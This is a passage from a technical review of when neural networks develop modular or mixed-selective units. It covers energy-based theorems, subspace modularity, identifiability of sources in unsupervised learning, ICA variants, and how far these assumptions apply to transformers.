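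The clusters also had a causal role in networks with positive activity. When Driscoll and colleagues silenced the units most active during delayed responses, performance fell only on tasks with a delayed response. In tanh networks, they found similar relationships between tasks and proposed that the clusters were present but not aligned with individual units. The deletion results for Anti and DM1 support this proposal.

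These findings agree with the energy account about nonnegativity, but they are a weaker test of the energy penalty. Driscoll and colleagues penalised activity in all their networks. Saha and colleagues describe no such penalty, so their softplus networks may have formed unit clusters for another reason.

### Can the map create the modules?

A flexible enough map might produce a separation that the network does not have. Saha and colleagues checked for this in the motion and colour networks, where the learned maps had an average index of 0.26. Random maps that stretched the activity by the same amounts scored 0.0009, and maps they trained after shuffling the correct answers scored 0.01.

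Tasks that share computations were also hard to separate. One such pair was DM1 and a version with a delay between the stimuli, which adds a memory demand. Another was DM1 and a version in which the network also has to ignore a second set of stimuli. Even the best linear map that Saha and colleagues tried gave an index of only about 0.05 for these pairs. A network can therefore have subspace modularity for one pair of functions but not for another.

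### Images and sentences

Saha and colleagues looked in image models for separate subspaces for content (the scene in a picture) and style (its artistic rendering). They repainted 800 photographs in 800 styles and trained Q to place images with the same content close together in one block and images with the same style close together in another. The test set combined 100 new scenes with 100 new styles, so each image shared its content with 99 others and its style with another 99.

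For Swin-Base, an image-recognition model, they compared the 99 nearest neighbours of each image in the two blocks. When Q could only reorder the units, neighbours in the style block were 1.1 times as likely to share the image's style as neighbours in the content block. The ratio rose to 7.2 with a rotation and 16.1 with a general linear map. The corresponding ratio for content rose from 1.0 to 2.6 and then 5.3. Most other image models showed the same pattern, but the ratios for ResNets, an older family of networks, stayed below 1.3 even with a general linear map.

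Grammar and meaning also separated in three language models. The test checked whether a sentence's nearest neighbour was a paraphrase or a sentence with the same structure but different words. A score of 0 means that the intended kind of match was equally common in both blocks, and 1 means that it occurred only in the intended block. For GPT-2 XL, reordering units scored 0 for both grammar and meaning. Rotation scored 0.85 for grammar and 0.48 for meaning, and a general linear map scored 0.95 and 0.79.

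Two further controls supported the image results. Random labels for content and style gave ratios near 1. The method also failed to separate the content of handwritten-digit images from the digit's identity. This failure was expected because the content determines the identity.

However, these tests show only that the information is separable, not that the models use it separately. Saha and colleagues say that content and style, and grammar and meaning, dissociate under ablation, but in these models they measured retrieval and did not delete anything while the model performed a task. This matters because in their motion and colour networks, a linear regression on the activity along a single direction explained 77% of the variance in the motion signal, yet deleting that direction changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. The evidence for functional modules is therefore much stronger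 in the small recurrent networks than in the image and language models.

### When single-unit responses are unique

In *Convex Efficient Coding*, Dorrell and colleagues defend the study of single units. They measure the similarity between a population's responses to two inputs as the dot product of the two activity patterns. Rotating a code changes the tuning of its units but none of these similarities. In some problems, such as linear networks with suitable penalties, the optimal set of similarities is unique, so all optimal codes are rotations or reflections of each other. If the only rotations and reflections that keep every activity nonnegative are those that reorder the units, every optimal network contains the same units.

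Suppose two place cells, neurons that fire when an animal is in a particular place, respond to three locations with the patterns (0, 0), (3, 0) and (0, 3). Any rotation short of a quarter turn makes some activity negative, so the tuning of these cells is unique. If their fields overlap, the patterns might instead be (0, 0), (3, 1) and (1, 3). Rotating these by about 18 degrees gives (0, 0), (3.16, 0) and (1.90, 2.53), which keeps every activity nonnegative and leaves the energy and similarities unchanged. The first cell still responds at both of the last two locations, but the second now responds at only one. With two cells, the tuning is unique only if each is silent at some location where the other is active.

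For larger populations, the theorem uses an ellipse, as the test for modular units did. Each input is a point whose coordinates are the activities of the units. The ellipse is centred on the mean activity μ and consists of the points μ + x where xᵀF⁻¹x = 1. The diagonal entries of F are the squared mean activities, so the ellipse just touches zero activity for every unit. The off-diagonal entries can take any values that keep F positive definite. The single-unit responses are unique if the convex hull of the data encloses at least one such ellipse and touches it only along the unit axes.

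In the proof, a possible new unit has weights o, which form one row of the rotation matrix. Its lowest activity on the ellipse is o·μ − √(oᵀFo), which cannot be negative because the ellipse lies inside the hull. Therefore (o·μ)² ≥ oᵀFo. Summing this inequality over all the new units gives the squared length of μ on the left and the sum of the diagonal entries of F on the right. These are equal, so the inequality must be an equality for every new unit. Equality is possible only where the hull touches the ellipse, so each new unit is one of the old ones.

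Dorrell and colleagues proved that the condition is sufficient and conjectured that it may also be necessary. The condition is often computationally intractable to check in large populations. Their general argument also assumes that a network has more units than data points, which is not true of networks trained on large datasets.

The theorem conflicts with the subspace account less than it may seem to. It rules out other optimal networks with different units, but researchers can still find useful directions in the network that exists. It also does not imply that the units are modular, since a unique set of responses can be mixed-selective. And it does not apply to tanh networks, where the subspace account has its clearest support. Both views can also be partly right. Optimal codes keep range-independent variables in separate groups of units, but the units within a group may still be free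 to rotate among themselves. In that case, the groups are meaningful even though the tuning of each unit is not.

### Removing units or removing a subspace

Removing a function that has its own units requires only a list of those units, but removing one that occupies a subspace requires a map, which researchers have to learn from examples of both the function they want to delete and the one they want to keep. The deletion can still be permanent, because setting a block of z to zero is a linear operation. An engineer can multiply it into the weights that leave the layer, and the network then runs without any extra step.

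Deletion becomes riskier as the angle between the two functions' directions shrinks. In the example where they are 53 degrees apart, deleting one source while preserving the other can magnify an unrelated change in activity by a factor of up to 1.25. At 5 degrees, the factor can reach about 11. A general linear map may therefore separate two functions in principle but make the remaining one sensitive to noise.

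In another respect, the dissociation index is stricter than removal requires. It is positive only if each function can fail without the other, but deleting a skill only requires that the skill can fail without the other function failing too. For example, removing the memory that the delayed version of DM1 needs might leave ordinary DM1 intact, even though the index for the pair is close to zero.

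When Saha and colleagues deleted the residual block in the motion and colour networks, accuracy fell to about 72% on both tasks, so the block contained something that both used. Deleting only the motion subspace to protect colour would leave this shared part in place, which might make motion easier to relearn.

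## Can sources be recovered without labels?

Saha and colleagues needed labelled examples of two functions to find their subspaces. The energy theorems, however, describe networks that separate the sources of their data without labels, which seems to contradict a well-known impossibility theorem in machine learning.

### The impossibility theorem

Suppose the rat and the reward are each at the west or east end of the track, all four combinations are equally common, and a network sees only pictures of the track. The sources could be the rat's position and the reward's position, or the rat's position and whether the reward is at the same end as the rat. The variables in each pair are independent, each equally likely to take either of its two values, and either pair determines the picture, so no number of pictures can show which pair is the true one. A network that is modular for one pair is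 mixed-selective for the other.

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved this for continuous sources. Take any two or more independent sources that have a probability density. There are infinitely many one-to-one functions f for which f(s) has exactly the same distribution as s, although every component of f(s) depends on every source. The proof builds such a function in four steps:

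1. Replace the value of each source with its percentile, which makes every source uniform between 0 and 1.
2. Replace each percentile with the value at that percentile of a standard bell curve. The joint distribution is now a round cloud.
3. Rotate the cloud so that each new coordinate combines all the old ones. The distribution stays the same because the cloud is round.
4. Undo step 2 and then step 1, which restores the original distribution.

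For example, suppose the rat's position and the reward's location are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and the scrambling uses a 45-degree rotation. When both sources are 0.5, both scrambled variables are 0.5 too. Moving only the rat, to 0.9, changes both scrambled variables to about 0.82. Yet the scrambled variables are also independent and uniform between 0 and 1. They could have generated the same images through a process that first unscrambles them, so a method given only the images cannot determine which pair is the original.

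The theorem allows any function to generate the data. In practice, a process with an extra unscrambling step may be so complicated that a network that favors simple functions would never learn it. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) acknowledges that the theorem leaves out such structure in real data, and that the right assumptions may be enough in practice. Locatello and colleagues argue that assumptions are needed about both the model, so that it favors one solution, and the data, so that this solution is the true one.

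They also tested six existing methods by training more than 12,000 models on seven image datasets. The random seed and the strength of the penalties seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and they found no reliable way to identify good models without labels. Their longer study, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), reached the same conclusions with more than 14,000 models and eight datasets.

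### Why linear mixing is different

Requiring the mixing to be linear rules out the scrambling function, because steps 1 and 2 stretch the sources nonlinearly. Independent component analysis (ICA) assumes linear mixing, x = As, where x is the data, the sources s are independent, and the mixing matrix A is unknown. It looks for a linear transformation of x whose components are independent. Pierre Comon proved in 1994 that this recovers the sources, up to their order and scale, if at most one of them is normally distributed.

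*Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis for Discrete-Time and Continuous-Time Signals* (2021) explains that the proof depends on the fact that two weighted sums of independent variables can be independent of each other only if every variable that appears in both sums follows a bell curve. Two uniform sources, for example, fill a square. Rotating the square by 45 degrees makes the coordinates dependent, since one must be near zero when the other is at its extreme. Two bell-curve sources with equal spread form a round cloud that looks the same after any rotation, which is why the impossibility proof constructs such a cloud.

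Mark Plumbley introduced nonnegative ICA, which searches for nonnegative values instead of independence. Pehlevan, Mohan and Chklovskii (2017), in *Blind nonnegative source separation using biological neural networks*, describe its two steps. The first, called whitening, transforms the data linearly so that the components are uncorrelated and have equal variance, without subtracting the mean. The whitened data are a rotation of the sources, so the second step rotates them until no value is negative. Plumbley proved that this recovers the sources if they are independent, nonnegative and "well grounded", meaning that each has some probability of taking values arbitrarily close to zero.

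The reason is similar to the one in the energy argument. If an output gives some source a negative weight, the output becomes negative whenever that source is large and the others are close to zero. Independence ensures that this combination occurs. Only rotations that reorder the sources have no negative weights. Pehlevan and colleagues assume only that the sources are uncorrelated, but they acknowledge that this makes it hard to prove that the solution is unique. They also built a two-layer network that performs both steps with learning rules a brain could plausibly use, and *Biologically plausible single-layer networks for nonnegative independent component analysis* (2020) reduces this to one layer.

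The theorems by Whittington and colleagues assume sources with a limited range, nonnegative activity, a penalty on activity energy, and linear mixing and coding. The impossibility theorem does not apply because of the linearity assumption. Scrambling does not change the distribution of activity, so each unit's lowest activity and the activity energy stay the same. Without a restriction on the decoder, nonnegativity and the energy penalty could not distinguish the sources from their scrambled versions.

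### Tight scattering

Whittington and colleagues also needed the columns of the mixing matrix A to be at right angles, where column j is the pattern that source j leaves in the data. In *Convex Efficient Coding*, Dorrell and colleagues removed this restriction. They used the same nonnegative linear autoencoder and weight penalty as before, but the network now had to reproduce the data x. They proved that, in the best code, each unit tracks at most one source and at least one unit tracks each source if and only if the sources are "tightly scattered" with respect to A.

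Tight scattering is the earlier ellipse test with a new ellipse. The convex hull of the sources must enclose the ellipse yᵀF⁻¹y = 1 and touch it only along the source axes, where

F = λD(AᵀA)D − λ(AᵀA)⁻¹ − Σ.

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the sources, and AᵀA holds the dot products between the columns of A. D is a diagonal matrix with entries

Dⱼⱼ = √[(σⱼ² + mⱼ² + λ((AᵀA)⁻¹)ⱼⱼ) / (λ(AᵀA)ⱼⱼ)],

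where σⱼ² is the variance of source j and mⱼ is the distance from its mean to its lowest value. Each Dⱼⱼ equals one divided by the squared size of source j's encoding in the cheapest modular code.

The diagonal entries of F still work out to mⱼ², whatever the mixing. Overlap between columns changes only the other entries, so the ellipse fits into the same box as before but becomes longer and thinner along one of the diagonals. Suppose there are two sources with the same variance σ² and the same m, and the columns have length 1. If ρ is the cosine of the angle between the columns and c is the covariance of the sources, the off-diagonal entry is

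φ = ρ(σ² + m²) + 2λρ/(1 − ρ²) − c.

Overlap between the columns can cause mixing. Two independent sources that are uniform between −1 and 1 fill a square, which encloses the ellipse only if φ is between −1 and 1. When the weight penalty is very weak, φ is close to 4ρ/3, so the units mix once ρ exceeds 0.75, which is the 41-degree limit mentioned earlier. When λ is 1, the units mix if the columns are less than about 73 degrees apart. The strength of the weight penalty therefore affects whether the best code is modular, which it did not when the columns were at right angles.

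Overlap can also prevent mixing. Removing the points (−1, −1) and (1, 1) from the three-by-three grid lets a unit save energy by adding the sources. The hull of the remaining points is a hexagon, which encloses the ellipse only if φ is between −1 and −1/2. With columns at right angles, φ is 2/7, so the units mix. But if the columns are between 120 and 145 degrees apart and the weight penalty is very weak, φ falls in this range and the best code is modular. Columns that point in partly opposite directions favour a unit that subtracts the sources, which cancels the benefit of adding them.

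Earlier conditions for related problems were either necessary or sufficient, but not both. Dorrell and colleagues found one that is both by describing each code through the similarities between its responses to different inputs. In these terms the problem is convex, so a code is the best overall if no small change improves it. Checking small changes to the modular code is therefore enough to tell whether it is optimal.

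The condition explains when recovery succeeds, but nobody can check it from the data alone because it depends on the unknown sources and mixing matrix. It also shows that a low-energy network can fail where another method would succeed. If two independent uniform sources have columns 30 degrees apart in the mixing matrix, the best low-energy code mixes them, but ICA still recovers them because whitening removes the overlap between the columns.

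### Ways round the theorem for nonlinear mixing

When the mixing is nonlinear, recovering the sources usually requires extra information. Researchers can label a few examples, show the network pairs of examples that differ in only one or a few sources, or use the order of the examples in time. *Operationalizing Quantized Disentanglement* (2025) describes exact recovery as impossible without such information or a stronger assumption about the mixing.

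Approximate recovery is possible under a different assumption. *On the Identifiability of Quantized Factors* (2023) considers sources whose probability density jumps at certain values, where the position of each jump in one source does not depend on the other sources. A plot of the sources against each other shows these jumps as a grid of sharp edges. Smooth mixing can bend the grid but cannot erase it, so the data can be used to tell which cell of the grid each example came from. The cell gives the interval that each source is in, though not its exact value. The sources do not have to be independent. The result is consistent with the impossibility theorem because the scrambling function is not smooth where the density jumps, but has kinks there. In practice, a finite dataset blurs the edges, and the 2023 work left an effective training method to future research.

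| Approach | Assumptions about the sources | Mixing | What it recovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICA | Independent, at most one bell curve | Linear | Each source |
| Nonnegative ICA | Independent, nonnegative, well grounded | Linear | Each source |
| Energy theorem | Independent, limited range | Linear, columns at right angles | Each source |
| Tight scattering | Hull encloses the ellipse | Linear | Each source |
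| Quantized factors | Density jumps that form a grid | Any smooth function | The interval each source is in |

### Tests on images

The usual test of nonlinear recovery is Shapes3D, a set of computer-generated images of simple scenes in which six factors, such as wall colour and object shape, vary independently. Whittington and colleagues used these images to test their constraints on a variational autoencoder (VAE). For each image, a VAE assigns every hidden variable a bell curve instead of a single value, and a penalty pulls these curves towards a standard one. The β-VAE, a common method for separating sources, strengthens this penalty.

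Whittington and colleagues trained a VAE, using a ReLU to keep the means of its latent distributions nonnegative and penalizing squared weights. The VAE's own penalty already limits activity. Stronger weight penalties separated the sources better, and the model generally scored higher than any β-VAE they trained. Adding a ReLU to the β-VAE also improved it.

A later comparison, *Disentanglement via Latent Quantization* (Hsu, Dorrell and colleagues, 2023), was less favourable. It tested several methods on Shapes3D and three other image datasets. Whittington and Dorrell, who developed the biological constraints, took part in the study. The table gives each method's modularity score, which is 1 if each hidden variable carries information about only one source.

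| Method | Shapes3D | Average of four datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Plain autoencoder | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Autoencoder with biological constraints | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| β-VAE | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Latent quantization | 0.95 | 0.76 |
| Latent quantization without weight decay | 0.69 | 0.63 |

Autoencoders with the biological constraints did clearly better than a plain autoencoder, but overall slightly worse than the β-VAE. The two studies used different scores and networks, which may explain why their results conflict.

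Dorrell and colleagues used latent quantization, the most successful method, when they removed corners from image data. For each hidden variable, the network learns ten permitted values and rounds the encoder's output to the nearest one. It has to build many codes from these few values, which encourages it to give each value a consistent meaning. Unusually strong weight decay also favours a simple relationship between codes and images.

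Rounding alone does not avoid the impossibility theorem. In the example with the rat and the reward, both pairs of variables fit equally well into two hidden variables with two values each. Weight decay could distinguish them, because a decoder that starts from "same end or not" has to compute an exclusive-or to work out where the reward is. The drop in the table when Hsu and colleagues removed weight decay fits this explanation. However, they write that they do not understand why the method works so well. They also worry that it may suit the benchmarks too closely, since the sources in these datasets are discrete, like the network's hidden variables.

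### Factorised support with correlated sources

Roth and colleagues turned their criterion, that every combination of values should occur, into a training penalty. For each pair of hidden variables, their method lists the values that each variable takes in a batch of images and forms every combination. The penalty is the largest distance from any of these combinations to the nearest actual image's code. A separate reconstruction loss stops the network from shrinking all codes to a single point.

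This criterion identifies the sources if they fill a box and the mixing is linear, because any linear mixture slants the box so that it no longer contains every combination. The criterion is not enough for nonlinear mixing, since the scrambling function also preserves the support. Roth and colleagues acknowledge that they still rely on preferences built into the network's architecture.

The models were trained on data with various correlations and tested on uncorrelated data. On Shapes3D without correlations, the penalty raised the β-VAE's median separation score from 70.7 to 91.2 out of 100. When one factor was correlated with all the others, the score rose from 38.0 to 63.5. The gains were smaller on MPI3D, a dataset of images of a real robot arm, where the score rose from 25.6 to 32.8 without correlations and from 11.8 to 16.1 when one factor was correlated with all the others.

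Correlation lowered the scores even with the penalty. Every combination of values was possible in principle, but some were so rare that they were effectively missing. In the settings with one to three correlated pairs, Roth and colleagues made a combination less likely the further apart its two values were. Under their formula, opposite extremes were about 10²² times less likely than matching values, so no realistic dataset would include them. The experiments show that the penalty helps when sources are strongly correlated, but not how well it works when the data include those opposite extremes.

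### How far the proofs reach

When both the mixing and the code are linear, the tight scattering condition determines when a low-energy network recovers the sources. The proof does not extend to nonlinear codes, even if the mixing is linear. The nonlinear mixed code in the correction by Whittington and colleagues uses half the activity energy of the best linear code with the same sum of squared read-out weights.

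One such code rotates the two uniform sources used earlier by 45 degrees and gives each rotated variable one unit for its positive values and another for its negative values. All four units are mixed-selective, and none needs a bias. With the same total read-out weight as before, they use an energy of 1.33, compared with 2.67 for the best linear code. Splitting the original sources in the same way gives a modular code that also uses 1.33, so modular units no longer use less energy than these mixed ones.

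The evidence that sources can be recovered after nonlinear mixing comes only from experiments, mostly on artificial images with a few sources. Even in these experiments, researchers have generally needed the true sources to measure success and choose between models. Nonnegativity and low energy use therefore don't guarantee that the units of a nonlinear network match the sources of its data. To check whether they match, researchers have to vary one known source at a time and see which units respond.

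## Nonlinear units, ReLU networks and transformers

The energy theorems assume that a unit's activity is a weighted sum of the sources plus a constant, but most networks in practical use apply nonlinear functions such as the ReLU. On 20 October 2026, Whittington and colleagues issued a correction showing that Theorem 2 is false for nonlinear codes, after Jacob Zavatone-Veth found an error in their proof. Theorem 1 and the later inequality for dependent sources still hold because they always assumed a linear code. For nonlinear codes, Whittington and colleagues now rely on simulations alone.

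### What the original proof left out

The original proof derived the activities from the data by inverting the read-out. This recovers only the part of the activity that the read-out uses, and any remaining activity may be a nonlinear function of the sources.

Suppose a read-out recovers a signal u by subtracting one unit's activity from another's. Adding the same amount to both units doesn't change the output. A linear code with activities u/2 and −u/2 needs a constant added to each to keep them nonnegative, and the constant has to be large enough for the most extreme example. A nonlinear code can add |u|/2 instead, which is just enough for each example:

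u/2 + |u|/2 = max(0, u) and −u/2 + |u|/2 = max(0, −u).

The first of these two ReLU units, called an ON unit, is active when u is positive, and the second, an OFF unit, is active when u is negative.

The mixed code described at the end of the previous section, which is the counterexample by Whittington and colleagues, uses two such pairs. The two independent sources, e₁ and e₂, are uniform between −1 and 1. The network has to reproduce four sensor readings, which are half of e₁ + e₂, e₁ − e₂, −e₁ + e₂ and −e₁ − e₂. It has four units, and its squared read-out weights add up to 4. With u = (e₁ + e₂)/√2 and v = (e₁ − e₂)/√2, the activities are

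max(0, u), max(0, v), max(0, −u) and max(0, −v).

For example, if e₁ is 0.6 and e₂ is 0.2, the first two units have activities of about 0.57 and 0.28, and the other two have zero activity. The first sensor reading equals u/√2, so the read-out subtracts the third unit's activity from the first's and divides by √2. It computes the other three readings in the same way.

Only one unit in each pair is active at a time, so the sum of the squared activities is u² + v², which equals e₁² + e₂². Its average is 2/3, compared with 4/3 for the best linear code. Both figures are half those in the previous section, where the squared read-out weights added up to only 2.

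Whittington and colleagues also prove that no nonnegative code can have an average energy below 2/3. They compare the activity patterns for an example e and its mirror image −e. The read-out must turn the difference between the two patterns into 2e. Since its weights are limited, the squared difference must average at least 4/3. Two nonnegative patterns never have a negative dot product, so their squared difference is at most the sum of their energies. The two energies must therefore add up to at least 4/3 on average, so the average energy per pattern is at least 2/3.

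### A tie between modular and mixed units

The counterexample does not show that low energy favours mixing, because splitting the original sources into ON and OFF pairs gives a modular code with the same energy. Whittington and colleagues do not make this comparison, but it follows from their formula, which gives 2/3 at every rotation angle, including zero.

The comparison of mirror images can be taken further, because it does not require independent or uniform sources. It only requires each combination of values to be as common as its mirror image. Suppose, as before, that the columns of the mixing matrix are at right angles and that only activity and read-out weights carry a cost. For two sources, the lowest possible energy is then

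(2/K)(√v₁ + √v₂)²,

where K is the sum of the squared read-out weights and v₁ and v₂ are the variances of the two principal components. The best modular code made of ON and OFF pairs has the same formula with the variances of the sources themselves. The two energies are equal if the sources are uncorrelated, and the modular code uses more if they are correlated.

Under this derivation, which goes beyond the published correction, range no longer matters for such sources. Modular and mixed codes tie if the sources are uncorrelated, even when the corners of the joint distribution are empty, while any correlation means that the best code contains mixed units, even when every corner is full.

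When the rat and the reward are at the same end of the track 90% of the time, the linear theorem favours modular units. The principal components have variances of 1.8 and 0.2, as before. With K = 4, however, the best nonlinear code uses an energy of 1.6, while modular units use 2, whether or not they are split into pairs. This nonlinear code has ON and OFF units for the sum and the difference of the two sources. The sum is nonzero only when the rat and the reward are at the same end, and the difference only when they are at opposite ends, so each of the four units responds to one combination of positions.

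The network only has to report the two sources, and these units save energy because some combinations are much more common than others. Even so, they look just like the units that the computation account would explain by the need to respond to combinations.

### When ON and OFF pairs pay

Splitting a variable into an ON and an OFF channel does not always save energy. The retina splits many signals this way, but sparse codes in the cortex generally do not. In *Convex Efficient Coding*, Dorrell and colleagues derive when splitting stops being worthwhile, confirming an earlier conjecture that this depends on sparsity.

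One unit can represent a single variable I, whose lowest value is 0, with an activity of αI and a read-out weight of 1/α. With a weight penalty of strength λ, the loss is α²⟨I²⟩ + λ/α², where the angle brackets denote an average. The minimum loss over α is 2√(λ⟨I²⟩).

Now let this unit respond only to values above a small threshold b, and add an OFF unit that is active only when I = 0. The change has two effects:

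- The OFF unit adds 2b√λ√P(I=0) to the loss, where P(I=0) is the probability that the variable is zero.
- The ON unit's activity falls by αb whenever I is above the threshold, which reduces the loss by about 2b√λ⟨I⟩/√⟨I²⟩.

A single channel is therefore better if

P(I=0) > ⟨I⟩²/⟨I²⟩.

This problem is convex in the same sense as the one behind tight scattering, so a code that no small change can improve is the best code overall. When Dorrell and colleagues made a variable zero more often in simulations, the OFF units covered less and less of its range and disappeared at the predicted point.

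Suppose a variable is zero with probability S and otherwise uniform between 0 and 1. Its mean is (1 − S)/2 and its mean square is (1 − S)/3, so the right side of the condition is ¾(1 − S). A single channel is better when S is above 3/7, or about 43%. Features in the toy model of superposition have this distribution. At the sparsities of 80% and 90% described earlier, an OFF unit would waste energy. For a feature that is either present or absent, one channel is better if the feature is present in fewer than half of all examples.

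This is because an OFF unit for a rare feature would be active most of the time, using energy to signal the feature's absence when absence could simply be the read-out's default.

### Sparse features that appear together

Sparsity can also favor modular units over mixed ones when the two would otherwise be tied. Suppose two independent features are each present in 10% of examples, and the squared read-out weights add up to 2. A separate unit for each feature gives an energy of 0.20. A code rotated by 45 degrees needs one unit for the sum of the features and an ON and OFF pair for their difference, which gives an energy of about 0.29. Rotation therefore increases energy even with nonlinear units when the features are sparse and independent.

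The outcome changes if the features often appear together. Let p be the probability that each feature is present and q the probability that both are. Suppose each feature has its own unit, and we add a third unit that is active only when both features are present and takes over a small share ε of reproducing them.

For each unit, the best balance between activity and read-out weights gives a loss of 2√λ times the root-mean-square activity times the length of the read-out vector. The third unit has to raise two outputs, so it adds 2√λ·ε√(2q). The other two units can each be less active when both features are present, which together saves 2√λ·2εq/√p. The third unit lowers the loss if

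2q/√p > √(2q), or q > p/2.

Mixed units are thus worthwhile if, when one feature is present, the other is present more than half the time. For rare features, a longer calculation with the dual problem shows that separate units are the best nonnegative code below that threshold. This rule follows from the penalties in *Convex Efficient Coding* but does not appear in the paper.

If each feature appears in 10% of examples and both appear together in 8%, the best code gives half of the joint response to the third unit. This lowers the energy from 0.20 to 0.18 with the same total read-out weight. The first two units also become mixed-selective, because each is half as active when the other feature is present.

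All four combinations occur in this example, so the sources are range independent and the linear theorem favours separate units. For nonlinear units, the choice depends on how often the features occur together. A rare combination that fills an empty corner of the joint range hardly changes the energy of a nonlinear code, but in the linear theory it can determine whether separate or mixed units are favoured.

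### ReLU networks with a penalty on incoming weights

The ReLU networks in the experiments described earlier were very sensitive to missing corners, which is puzzling if nonlinear codes can ignore range. The sensitivity may arise because training usually penalises incoming weights as well as read-out weights. An ON and OFF pair needs two sets of each, while a single unit with a bias needs only one.

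The size of this effect can be worked out for a source with variance σ² and a range from −a to a. With both sets of weights penalised, the lowest loss is 2√(λ(σ² + a² + λ)) for a single unit and 2√(2λ(σ² + 2λ)) for an equal pair. The pair is better only if

a² − σ² > 3λ.

For a source uniform between −1 and 1, λ must therefore be below about 0.22. In the simulations with six sources, which ranged from 0 to 1, the limit is about 0.06. Whittington and colleagues set the weight penalty to a tenth of the activity penalty, so λ was 0.1. This is above the 0.06 limit, so a single unit with a bias is better than a pair, which may be why their ReLU networks behaved much like linear ones. The comparison is approximate because the limits are for a network with one hidden layer, and their ReLU networks had five.

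Similarly, when the rat and the reward are at the same end 90% of the time, the code with one unit for each combination loses its advantage over two modular units if λ exceeds about 0.1. Whether a ReLU network follows the linear theory may therefore depend on λ, a training setting unrelated to the data. Training the same network with several values of λ would test this.

Dorrell and colleagues prove that training a wide ReLU network with one hidden layer can also be a convex problem, so any locally optimal set of similarities is globally optimal. This makes a full theory of such networks more feasible, but they do not use the result to derive a condition for modular units. The version of the problem they list penalises read-out weights but not incoming weights.

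They also relax the assumption of exact reproduction, though only for linear codes, by including squared error in the loss. The test for modular units is still whether the convex hull of the data encloses an ellipse, but the ellipse's shape now depends on how strong the penalties are. In one of their examples, the same dataset led to modular units under weak penalties and mixed units under strong ones.

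When the columns of the mixing matrix are at right angles, allowing errors changes the ellipse only if the sources are correlated. A positive correlation then stretches the ellipse in the direction that favours a unit encoding the sum of the sources. So even in a linear network, correlation matters more when the network is allowed to make errors.

### Which assumptions hold in a transformer

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, differ from the networks in the theory in more than their activation functions. A transformer turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a list of numbers, called the residual stream because each layer adds its output to the list instead of replacing it. Attention layers move information between tokens. Feed-forward layers process each token separately by passing the residual stream through a layer of hidden units and adding a linear function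 of their activities to it. These hidden units are the closest match to the units in the theory.

The table compares the assumptions with a ReLU network built to test the theory and with a typical transformer.

| Assumption | ReLU test network | Feed-forward units | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonnegative activity | Yes | Depends on the activation function | No |
| Cost of activity | Yes | Usually none | Usually none |
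| Weight penalty | Yes | Usually weight decay | Usually weight decay on connected layers |
| Exact reproduction | Nearly | No | No |
| Linear read-out | Yes | Yes, into the residual stream | Yes, after normalisation |
| More units than sources | Yes | Unlikely | Unlikely |

Early transformers used ReLUs in their feed-forward layers, but many later ones use other functions, such as the GELU (Gaussian error linear unit). The GELU is a smooth version of the ReLU whose output can be slightly negative, though never below about −0.17. If a unit's signal varies by much more than 0.17, it still needs a bias nearly as large as a ReLU would need. Modules also formed in networks with leaky ReLUs, which suggests that small negative values need not prevent modularity.

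Gated units depart further from the energy theory. They multiply two functions of the input, and in common designs one of these can take either sign. A single gated unit can therefore carry a positive or negative signal without a bias or an OFF partner. Without a bias, rotating the code does not change its energy, so the main argument for modular units no longer applies. A gated layer still has meaningful axes, because the multiplication happens separately in each unit, but the energy theory does not predict what those units should represent.

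The residual stream can also take either sign, and no activation function acts on its coordinates one by one. Rotating the directions in which every layer writes to the stream, and undoing the rotation wherever a layer reads from it, would leave the output unchanged. So would a similar rotation between the matrix an attention head uses to extract information from a token and the one it uses to write that information back. In these parts of a transformer, the theory gives no reason to expect modular coordinates, regardless of the data.

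Transformer language models are generally trained to predict the next token, also without a penalty on hidden activity. A hidden unit can then have a large bias without being penalised, so nonnegativity no longer favours any angle. Weight decay does not replace the missing penalty, because a single unit with a large bias needs half the total squared weight of an ON and OFF pair, and a rotated set of such units needs no more than a modular set.

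Dropout, which switches off random units during training, comes closer to an energy penalty. With a linear read-out and a squared-error loss, it adds a term to the expected error for each unit, proportional to the unit's average squared activity times its squared outgoing weights. A large bias increases this term, so dropout favors small biases. But many large language models are trained with little or no dropout.

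Weight decay also differs from the penalty in the theorems. Language models commonly use optimisers such as AdamW, which scales the update to each weight separately and then shrinks all weights by a fixed fraction. This is not the same as minimising the sum of squared weights. The separate scaling may favour the axes for reasons unrelated to energy, so aligned units in a transformer would not by themselves support the energy account.

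Normalisation layers complicate the idea of penalising activity. A transformer typically divides the residual stream's values by their root-mean-square before passing them to a layer. Doubling every value therefore doesn't change the layer's input, so a penalty on the size of the stream would mostly just shrink it. Normalisation does make a constant offset wasteful, because the offset takes up part of a fixed total, but the stream doesn't need one since its values can be negative. The feed-forward hidden units come after normalisation, so their total activity isn't fixed.

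A language model is also scored on the probability it gives to the next token, not on reproducing its sources, so representing a combination helps only as far as it improves predictions. A very rare combination may therefore affect the loss too little to influence the code, even if it fills a corner.

The read-out assumption holds more closely, since a feed-forward layer's output is a linear function of its hidden activities. But the theorem also requires the read-out's targets to be specified. In the middle of a transformer, the targets are whatever later layers use, which no one specifies in advance. They may include combinations of sources as well as the sources themselves.

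Finally, transformers probably have too few units to give every feature its own. The smallest version of GPT-2 has 768 numbers in its residual stream and 3,072 hidden units in each feed-forward layer, too few for each of the 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary to have its own unit in a layer, let alone each fact or concept. Some mixing in language models therefore probably comes from superposition, whatever the range of the features. Dorrell and colleagues note that limiting the number of units makes their optimisation problem non-convex, but their results still hold if the best code without the limit uses few enough units to satisfy it.

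### A test that is still missing

No published work appears to have tested the range criterion in a transformer. The closest evidence comes from small feed-forward and recurrent networks and from image autoencoders, which were designed to meet at least some of the theory's assumptions.

A direct test would be to train small transformers on artificial sequences with known sources. One group of models would be trained on every combination of the sources, a second on data that leaves out certain extreme combinations, and a third on every combination but in strongly correlated proportions. The sources should be equally dependent in the second and third groups, as in the earlier experiments with images. Some of the models would have ReLU units and an activity penalty, and the others would keep their usual form, to show whether any effect of range depends on those constraints.

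Sparse features would help distinguish the linear and nonlinear versions of the energy account more clearly. Researchers could keep all four combinations of two features in the data and vary how often the features appear together. The linear theorem favours separate units however often this happens, while the nonlinear calculation favours mixed units once each feature accompanies the other more than half the time. A penalty on incoming weights should raise that threshold.

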